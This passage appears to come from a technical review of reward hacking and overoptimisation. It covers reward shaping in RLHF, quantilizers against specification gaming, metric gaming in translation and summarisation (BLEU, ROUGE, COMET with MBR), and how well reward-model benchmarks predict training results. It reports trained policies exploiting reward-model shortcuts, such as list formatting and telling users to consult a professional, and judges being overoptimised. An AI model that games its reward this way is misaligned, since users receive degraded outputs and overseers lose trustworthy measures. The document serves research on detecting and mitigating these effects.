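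Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the raw reward makes the second answer 10 times as likely relative to the first, while the transformed reward makes it only 1.01 times as likely. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell these answers apart. Two of them, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch, later worked on Zhang and colleagues' method for making finer distinctions among the best answers, so the two positions are less opposed than they look.

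In their experiments, policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates at every KL divergence. They also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Neither subtracting the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid helped by itself.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested this transformation against several others. Their own, called PAR, uses $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ without the logarithm, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, an older policy gradient method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. These are win rates against the starting model after one epoch, adjusted for length, so 50% means no improvement:

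| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

PAR did best, but simple rescaling came close, even though it shrinks every gap between rewards by the same factor instead of flattening the top. Shrinking the gaps makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, and Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty directly also improved the win rate. Much of PAR's benefit may therefore come from weaker optimisation and a more stable critic. Its effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic and already rescales the rewards in each group.

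Flattening doesn't affect best-of-N with a single reward model, but it can matter when a developer adds two rewards together. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The two answers have the same total raw reward, but the transformed rewards favour the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

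### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, published in 2016, does not distinguish among the top-scoring actions. It ranks actions by score and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$ of some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. *New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the main guarantee that with $q=0.1$, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of acting at random from the base distribution. This holds because no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

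Applied to the four scorers from the earlier examples, with $q=0.1$, this gives the following expected quality:

| Scorer | Best of 64 | Random choice from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.985 | 0.950 |
| A (reverses the order of the top tenth) | 0.915 | 0.950 |
| B (orders only the top tenth correctly) | 0.984 | 0.950 |
| C (puts the worst 1% above everything else) | 0.520 | 0.860 |

Ignoring the order within the top tenth helps with A and C, whose highest scores are misleading, and hurts with B and the perfect scorer. With C, the quantilizer picks one of the terrible outputs 10% of the time, which is the most the guarantee allows.

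Best-of-10 also makes no output more than 10 times as likely, but it reaches only 0.909 with the perfect scorer and 0.823 with C. This fits Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit.

The guarantee covers a single choice. If an agent makes ten choices in a row with $q=0.1$, it can make a sequence of actions up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the guarantee offers little protection. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the base distribution.

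Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on how the proxy can be wrong. The guarantee is useful if the proxy may greatly overrate an action but can't greatly underrate one. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, either full optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If both kinds of error are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

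Carey tested quantilizers in three simple simulated tasks with flawed rewards, such as a hopping robot that earned reward for leaning forward. In all three, the quantilizers achieved higher true reward than agents that optimised the flawed reward. But they did clearly better than imitation of human demonstrations only with the hopping robot, at $q=0.01$, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Most of the protection against the flawed rewards therefore came from staying close to human behaviour.

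A similar idea is now used to select outputs. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as the number of candidates (N) grows, selection increasingly favours actions with overestimated scores. It also tested a softer rule that spreads the choice over several high-scoring actions.

### When to merge and when to separate

Suppose that before training, a policy writes a poor answer half the time and two better answers, X and Y, a quarter of the time each. The scorer gives the poor answer 0, X 0.8 and Y 1. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy writes Y about 98% of the time and X about 2%. If the developer merges the top two scores, the optimal policy writes X and Y about half the time each. The poor answer, which has a true quality of 0, almost disappears in both cases.

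| True quality of X and Y | Average quality, separate scores | Average quality, merged scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.996 | 0.900 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 0.804 | 0.900 |

If Y is better, merging lowers quality by almost a tenth. If the scorer has the order wrong, merging raises quality by about as much. If X and Y are equally good, merging doesn't change average quality but almost halves the KL divergence, from 1.30 to 0.69, and the policy keeps both kinds of answer.

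When one answer is truly better and the scorer picks it with probability $a$, separate scores give higher average quality than tied scores whenever $a$ is above one half, so even a weakly informative scorer helps. The extra KL divergence raises this threshold somewhat, and GRPO raises it further by amplifying small gaps within a group.

Best-of-N has no such extra drawbacks. Merging a range of scores into one replaces $Q(u)$, the mean true quality at each score quantile, with its average over that range. Because best-of-N puts more weight on higher quantiles, merging lowers expected quality if $Q$ rises across the range and raises it if $Q$ falls. Independent normal errors never make $Q$ fall, so they are no reason to merge scores for best-of-N. Systematic overrating of bad outputs and errors with heavy enough tails are both reasons to merge them.

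The two approaches also start from scorers with opposite faults. A rubric with a few yes-or-no criteria gives many unequal answers the same score, so a well-chosen criterion can add missing information. A neural reward model gives almost every answer a different score, even when answers are equally good, so there is more to gain from merging scores. The better approach also depends on the task. All correct answers are equally good when the task is to name a Wimbledon winner, but a working program that runs seven times as fast as another is clearly better.

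## What happens when an evaluation metric becomes the training target?

Researchers designed BLEU, ROUGE and COMET to compare systems, and later optimised systems to score well on them. Training on a metric can make it overstate a system's improvement and rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a translation system has a true quality of 70 and scores 70, and training on the metric raises its score to 80 but its true quality only to 73. If a competitor that never trained on the metric has a true quality of 76 and scores 76, the metric now ranks the worse system first.

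Inflated scores distort a ranking only when the inflation differs between systems. If the competitor had trained in the same way and gained the same seven unearned points, it would score 83, and the ranking would be correct.

### BLEU and ROUGE as rewards

The early experiments, from around 2015, tried to fix a mismatch between training and use, which Gehrmann describes in his history of the field. In ordinary training, a model sees the correct previous words at every step and learns to predict the next one. In use, it continues its own text, and developers judge the result with a metric. Policy gradient methods offered a way to train on the metric directly, because they need only a score for each sampled output.

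The metrics of the time counted words shared with a human-written reference, and models trained on them learned to produce the right words without forming fluent sentences. Developers often combined optimizing the metric with ordinary training to limit this problem. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a system that Wu and colleagues built in 2016, but that the gain did not show up in human evaluation.

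It wasn't clear that the metric caused such gains. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, whatever its quality, the score rose to 30.72.

They suspect that both runs mostly made the model more confident in what it already preferred. The model samples its most likely words most often, so most updates make those words even more likely. In about half the cases where the reference word wasn't the model's first choice, it wasn't in the top three either. In simulations, training rarely made such a word the model's first choice, even after a million steps.

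Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test in two settings. In one, the model had already learned from the same kind of text. In the other, it had to adapt to a new kind. These are its BLEU scores on held-out text:

| Training | Familiar text | New kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
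| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared with each other | 34.68 | 27.08 |

So the reward does matter when the model has something left to learn. The constant reward did nothing in either setting. Gains on familiar text were small with any reward, which may explain why Choshen and colleagues saw so little difference. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured success in BLEU, the same metric that supplied the reward, so their experiment shows that training can raise BLEU but doesn't show that readers would prefer the translations.

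In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then used best-of-N to optimise either ROUGE or a reward model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality peaked at a smaller N and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model.

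The team also checked how often each scorer gave the higher score to whichever of two summaries people preferred. ROUGE did so about 57% of the time for summaries from models trained only to imitate human-written ones, but about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, for summaries from a model trained on human feedback. On those same summaries, the learned reward models still did so 62% of the time.

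ROUGE scores didn't distinguish between the better model's summaries. Optimisation hadn't caused this failure, because ROUGE had played no part in training that model. The reward models still evaluated the summaries more accurately than ROUGE, even though they were the same kind of reward model that had been used to train the model.

Training on the learned reward improved the summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. But the learned reward had faults. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Differences in length explained about a third of the largest model's advantage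 over imitation. Strongly optimising an earlier reward model eventually made summaries worse.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) suggests why ROUGE had seemed good enough. ROUGE correlates well with human judgment when scores are averaged over many summaries to compare systems, but on 2,500 individual summaries, its scores hardly indicated which ones people liked. A reward learned from human ratings correlated much better with human judgments of individual summaries, and models trained on that reward earned significantly higher human ratings than the best earlier systems.

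### What minimum Bayes risk decoding exposed in COMET

COMET is a neural network that takes the source text, a translation and a reference, and predicts the score a person would give the translation. Its scores match human ratings much more closely than BLEU's do, so it should be safer to optimise. One way to test this is to use COMET to pick the best of many translations and examine the mistakes in the ones it picks.

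*Minimum Bayes risk decoding*, or MBR, does this without needing a human reference. The model samples a pool $C$ of translations for a source text $x$. A metric $u$ then scores each candidate $h$ against every candidate $h'$ in the pool as if $h'$ were the reference, and the candidate with the highest average wins:

$$
y^*=\arg\max_{h\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C}u(x,h,h').
$$

The idea is that a translation close to most of the others is probably right, since random mistakes differ from sample to sample. This works only if the metric penalises mistakes enough. Suppose 90% of the pool has the correct year in a sentence and 10% has a wrong one, and the metric subtracts $c$ when two years don't match. A candidate with the correct year loses $0.1c$ on average, and one with the wrong year loses $0.9c$. The wrong one still comes out ahead if its wording scores more than $0.8c$ higher, which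 slightly better phrasing can achieve when $c$ is small.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found many such cases with pools of 100 samples. One German sentence described a musician who left a band in 1970. Selecting with chrF++, a metric that counts shared words and character sequences, gave a clumsy translation with the correct year, while selecting with COMET gave a smoother one that said 1980.

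To measure this, they automatically counted matching numbers and personal names in about 1,000 texts per translation direction. The scores below combine the share of expected numbers and names that a translation contains with the share of its own that are correct. They are compared with the scores for beam search, the usual method, which looks for the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability.

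| Method | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with COMET (2020), retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

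Automatic matching counts legitimate variation, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", as a mismatch, and even a second human translation scored only 73.7 and 77.7 on names. So Amrhein and Sennrich checked the number mismatches by hand. Genuine errors affected 4.6% of numbers with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. Retraining the 2020 version on additional synthetic data reduced the weakness but didn't remove it.

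COMET had passed an earlier test of this ability. In the 2021 WMT metrics competition, it usually scored a correct human translation above a copy with swapped numbers. The copy differed only in its numbers, so even a tiny penalty was enough to rank it lower. Candidates in a real pool differ in many ways at once, so one with a wrong number can still win if the penalty is too small.

Part of the problem may come from MBR itself, because it uses machine translations as references and COMET's training didn't include such references. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore also chose the samples closest to two human translations. The gap between COMET and the older metrics shrank but didn't disappear. The translation models were also much weaker than current ones, and better models would probably produce fewer samples with wrong numbers.

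### When a metric grades a system it helped to build

Pombal and colleagues use the term *metric interference* for tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones. They had Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, produce 20 candidates per source text and used MBR with different metrics to choose among them. These are the results from English into Chinese, compared with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word. BLEURT is another neural metric, and chrF counts shared character sequences.

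| Selection | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |

Each metric used for selection scores its own selections highest. Between ordinary systems, a gain of more than one COMET point would mean that people almost certainly prefer the higher-scoring one. But COMET and BLEURT each score the translations selected by the other slightly below the greedy ones.

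To separate real improvement from inflation, Pombal and colleagues compared this gain with the gain from replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, which no metric had influenced. With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. With COMET selection, they moved together for about 63%, and for roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average.

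chrF is a poor judge of translations that use different words from the reference, so this disagreement alone doesn't prove that COMET was wrong. Human scores from WMT's 2024 competition showed a similar distortion, however. A Tower-v2 entry that used COMET for MBR came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to people.

The entry may still have been better than the same model without MBR. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred translations selected with quality metrics to those from ordinary decoding. Selection can therefore improve a system while making its scores useless for comparing it with other systems.

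When Kocmi and colleagues released WMT's preliminary automatic ranking in 2025, they warned of the same problem, saying the ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidates. Tencent's results that year, described earlier, suggest that training on related metrics can have the same effect. Human evaluation can correct for this, but it is too expensive to use everywhere. The competition covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and Kocmi and colleagues report that human annotators evaluated only about half of the pairs.

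Interference is weaker when the metric only helps to choose training data. Pombal and colleagues trained four copies of Gemma-2B, each on 80,000 example translations from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples at random for one copy and used a different metric to choose them for each of the others. The scores for two of the metrics show the pattern:

| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi (higher is better) | MetricX without a reference (lower is better) |
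|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.79 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 2.59 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 2.44 |

Filtering was a large improvement over random choice on both metrics and on most of the others. But each of the two metrics gives its highest score to the model trained on what that metric selected, so a developer can't tell from these two scores which filter is better.

### Does a second metric help?

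A common precaution is to tune on one metric and evaluate with another. A simple model shows when this works. Suppose two metrics score an output as

$$
s_1=q+c+e_1,\qquad s_2=q+c+e_2,
$$

where $q$ is true quality, $c$ is an error that both metrics make, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors of their own. Let these all be independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and, for each metric's own error, $\sigma_e^2$. If best-of-N selection with the tuning metric raises $s_1$ by an average of $g$, then on average

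$$
q\ \text{rises by}\ \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}\,g,
\qquad
s_2\ \text{rises by}\ \frac{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}\,g.
$$

The held-out metric removes the inflation that comes from $e_1$ but keeps the part that comes from $c$. If quality has a variance of 1 and each kind of error has a variance of 0.5, selection that raises the tuning metric by 2 points raises true quality by 1 and the held-out metric by 1.5. The held-out metric therefore still overstates the improvement by 0.5 points, half as much as the tuning metric does.

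In this example, the two metrics have a correlation of 0.75, which is also the correlation that Pombal and colleagues found between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. But metrics can correlate at 0.75 without sharing any error. If quality has a variance of 1.5 and each metric has independent error with a variance of 0.5, the correlation is still 0.75, but the held-out metric measures the gain correctly. A high correlation between two metrics is therefore a problem only if they still correlate after accounting for true quality, and checking this requires human ratings.

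Pombal and colleagues had such ratings for the Tower-v2 entry. For each pair of systems that included that entry, they compared a metric's confidence that one system was better with the confidence that human ratings supported, and scored how closely the two agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Scorer | All pairs with Tower-v2 | Only pairs with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (used to tune Tower-v2) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
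| MetricX-XL | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

None of the held-out metrics did better than COMET. The three neural ones probably share many of its errors because they use similar networks and training data. chrF works quite differently, but it is much less accurate and may be biased against systems tuned on neural metrics. A held-out metric has to be accurate as well as independent, as ROUGE's failure on Stiennon and colleagues' best summaries also shows.

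Pombal and colleagues' own correction, MINTADJUST, learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not help to select. For a tuned system, it then replaces the actual COMET score with the prediction, which is roughly the score such translations would have received without the tuning. The table shows a negligible improvement over plain COMET across all pairs and a small one among the strongest systems.

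With a different set of input metrics and more training systems, MINTADJUST reached 0.866 across all pairs. But Pombal and colleagues tried many combinations on the same test data, so the best score is probably higher than it would be on new data. The method also cannot correct an error that all its input metrics share.

Pombal and colleagues selected Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, a language model trained to grade text, which might seem more independent because it comes from outside translation research. The average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. The two scorers reward different things, but nobody rated these translations by hand, so we can't tell which scorer was more accurate.

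### Checking the selected images by hand

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) does include human judgments in its comparison of two ways to improve the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first was a public version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on GenEval, a metric that uses an object detector to check whether an image shows the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. The second was best-of-16 with the original model, where a *vision-language model* (a language model that also reads images) picked the one of 16 images that best fit the prompt.

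The test used 398 new prompts and two automatic judges, neither of which had supplied the reward or picked the images. One was a detector that worked much like GenEval, and the other was a vision-language model from a different family than the model that picked the images. People then judged the same images without knowing which model had made them. The table gives the percentage of images each judge passed and how often it passed images that people considered correct or wrong.

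| Judge | Best-of-16 | Trained model | Correct images passed (best-of-16 / trained) | Wrong images passed (best-of-16 / trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4 | 75.9 | – | – |
| Detector | 59.5 | 70.4 | 78.9 / 89.7 | 13.6 / 9.4 |
| Vision-language model | 77.1 | 76.6 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 34.7 / 18.8 |

The trained model was ahead by 5.5 points in human evaluation and by about 11 points when scored with the detector. There was almost no difference when scored with the vision-language judge.

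The last two columns explain the disagreement. If a share $p$ of a system's images is truly correct, and a judge passes a share $a$ of the correct images and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, then the judge reports a pass rate of

$$
pa+(1-p)b.
$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for both systems, the reported difference is $(a-b)$ times the true difference. A mediocre judge then makes the gap look smaller but still ranks the systems correctly. For instance, applying the detector's best-of-16 rates to both systems would shrink the gap from 5.5 points to 3.6.

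The detector missed 21% of the correct best-of-16 images but only 10% of the correct images from the trained model, so it favoured the system trained on a similar scorer. The vision-language judge recognised correct images from both systems equally well, but it passed far more of the wrong images from best-of-16 than from the trained model. Another vision-language model had already chosen each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to have mistakes that such models miss. Two more vision-language judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, made the same kind of error.

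The detector's bias came mostly from prompts about colours. The detector used the same colour classifier as GenEval, but replacing it with a classifier trained elsewhere didn't remove the bias. GenEval was also biased. On objects it can recognise, the official scorer and the version used as the reward measured gaps of 10 to 17 points where people saw gaps of 6 or 7.

The human result is fairly firm, since a second check, planned before its images were drawn, found a gap of 6.5 points. The claim about the judges is less certain because only the vision-language judge's difference from people remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests in the study.

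### Real gains from training on a metric

Training on GenEval visibly improved the image model. On the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. When a person looked through eight images from the original model, they found a correct one for only 52% of these prompts. For the other 319 prompts, three images from the original model were enough to match one from the trained model, so most of the improvement that extra images couldn't match was in positioning objects.

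Training also did more than make existing successes more frequent. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the original model did not, and the original model solved three that the trained model did not. Even with 1,024 attempts, the original model solved only 10 of those 20.

GenEval also worked better as a reward than as a selector. On prompts about objects its detector can recognise, a single image from the original model passed both of the study's automatic judges 27.2% of the time. Choosing the best of 16 images with GenEval raised this to 43.2%, slightly below the 46.0% for the vision-language picker. Training on GenEval raised the rate for a single image to 54.6%. The detector's bias may account for part of the trained model's advantage. Training also combines evidence from many prompts, so an occasional wrong score matters less than it does when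 choosing which image to keep.

The trained model's images became more alike, a drawback that GenEval doesn't measure. By Bhatnagar's measure, 32 images for one prompt amounted to 3.1 clearly different ones, compared with 4.3 for the original model.

Optimizing for a metric has also worked in translation. Amrhein and Sennrich cite human evaluations in which people preferred MBR with BLEURT to beam search when the underlying model was strong enough. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* introduces Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a model on preferences from a translation metric that needs no reference. Human evaluation confirmed that translations improved. All the languages of a multilingual model improved, even when the metric training covered only some of them. This suggests that the model learned more than the metric's quirks in particular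 languages, although a general quirk, such as a bias towards certain phrasing, could also spread between languages.

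## Do benchmark scores of reward models predict the results of training?

Benchmark scores usually predict how well a reward model picks the best of several outputs, but they predict the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. A very low score is a good reason to reject a reward model. Among reward models with decent scores, however, the one with the higher score can easily produce the worse policy.

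In the experiments behind these conclusions, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models or AI judges on fixed data, optimise against each, and check whether the more accurate ones give better results.

### Reward models that differ only in label noise

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same Llama model and the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model was used in turn as the reference scorer, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs, and optimised an 8-billion-parameter policy with best-of-N or PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty.

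Their measure of success resembles Landesberg's recovery:

$$
\frac{\text{gain in reference score from optimising the proxy}}{\text{gain in reference score from optimising the reference scorer itself}}.
$$

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for correlations of this size, although the 90 combinations come from only ten reward models. Choosing the most accurate proxy worked fairly well, but that proxy was often not the best of the nine. If a choice scores 1 for being the best, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, the most accurate proxy averaged 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. A random choice would average 0.31.

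Proxies of similar accuracy could also give quite different results, which wouldn't happen if their errors were only independent normal noise. In that case, the earlier formulas for ranking accuracy $a$ and for lucky errors combine to give the share of any gain in score that is real improvement:

$$
\text{real share of the gain}=\sin^2\!\bigl(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\bigr),
$$

which is 35% for an accuracy of 70%, 65% for 80% and 90% for 90%. Accuracy would then tell a developer everything about how misleading the score becomes. Wen and colleagues found clear exceptions to this relationship under best-of-N. With one reward model as the reference, true quality hardly fell as N grew. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, even though some of the accuracies were similar.

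The test pairs that best predicted results depended on the optimiser. Accuracy tracked best-of-N results most closely when the test compared middling outputs with poor ones. For PPO, accuracy on pairs of top and middling outputs was a better predictor. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises harder and so pushes the policy towards outputs that the reference scorer ranks highly. This fits the earlier mathematics of best-of-N and exponential tilting.

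PPO results were also harder to predict within particular subjects. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Best-of-N selects a response for each prompt separately, whereas PPO trains one model on all the prompts, so a flaw in the scores for one subject can affect the model's results in others.

### Good for selection, bad for training

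RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, provides the clearest contrast between selection and training. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. They measured how well the chosen answers did on seven other tests, including mathematics problems and programming tasks. The reward models' average results on these tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

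This figure depends partly on which language model wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but so many of those models' 16 answers were correct that the choice among them revealed little about the reward model. They kept the weaker model because its answers varied more. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model selects among answers of mixed quality, but weaker evidence that it does so when most of the answers are good.

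They also used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Its average on nine tests was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the policy's own model family, with similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
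| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column make sense.)

The three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing answers, but training with them barely improved the policy. Among the nine reward models in the first row, one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced as good a policy as one that scored 68.7.

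A correlation over all 17 reward models would hide this. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the published figures, is 0.72 for all 17 models and −0.72 without the three trained on reversed preferences. Outliers had the same effect on correlations for machine translation metrics. For best-of-16, the correlation among the remaining 14 reward models is still 0.66.

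Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They attribute the poor results to differences between the reward model and the policy, either in the model each started from or in the prompts each was trained on. The gap persisted with a weaker KL penalty, and four other benchmark scores showed the same pattern.

The reason for the mismatch is less clear. Both experiments started with the same language model, and the Llama-based reward models chose very well among its answers. So the mismatch probably comes from something that best-of-16 doesn't test, such as the size of the gaps between scores or the new kinds of answer that appear during training. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes, and it includes only three Llama-based reward models. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run,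 which would hide any later decline.

Other experiments also suggest that benchmark scores predict the results of selection better than those of training. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark brought larger best-of-N gains in programming and mathematics. Shang and colleagues trained each of four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO, with ArmoRM as the reference scorer. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in reference score was below 0.4, and negative in some settings, even though they measured accuracy on the prompts used for training. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so these results are compatible with no relationship or a moderate one.

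The difference from the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO makes sense, because their reward models shared a base model and a dataset and differed mainly in how many errors they made. Public reward models also differ in the kind of errors they make and in how they space their scores. Razin and colleagues showed that this spacing can matter as much as ranking.

*R-Align* (2026) describes two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that performed about equally well on three benchmarks. Each supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

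A benchmark closer to the reward model's intended use may predict results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

### Judges that reason before they answer

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that on a short-story writing task, the more accurate type of judge usually trained the worse policy, which they call an "evaluator–rewarder gap". The data were pairs of stories that Reddit users had posted in response to the same prompt.

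The experiment had three stages:

1. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which story in a pair had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs and served as the reference scorer.
2. The reference scorer relabelled about 21,800 pairs, which they used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-only" judges name the better story immediately, while "thinking" judges write out their reasoning first.
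3. Each judge then trained a policy through online DPO. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and pairs with contradictory verdicts drop out.

On fixed pairs of human-written stories, thinking judges agreed with the reference scorer more often than answer-only judges at every size. To compare the trained policies, Raychev and colleagues had the reference scorer judge their stories against each other and converted the results into Elo ratings. A gap of $g$ Elo points means that the higher-rated policy should win with probability

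$$
\frac{1}{1+10^{-g/400}}.
$$

The table gives the gap between the two policies' highest ratings during training. A positive gap means the answer-only judge trained the better policy.

| Policy size | Judge size | Elo gap | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
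| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five. These intervals account only for the sampling of comparisons, not for variation between training runs, because each setting had just one run per type of judge.

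A separate set of comparisons, with its own Elo scale, shows how the results changed over training when policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters. The policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961, and the one trained with the thinking judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. During that decline, the thinking judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. The Elo ratings are noisy, though, and the same policy was rated 577 ten steps before the end.

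Even among judges of the same type, the more accurate one didn't always train a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3%. Larger judges tended to train better policies, especially among answer-only judges. The 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge trained the best 4-billion-parameter policy.

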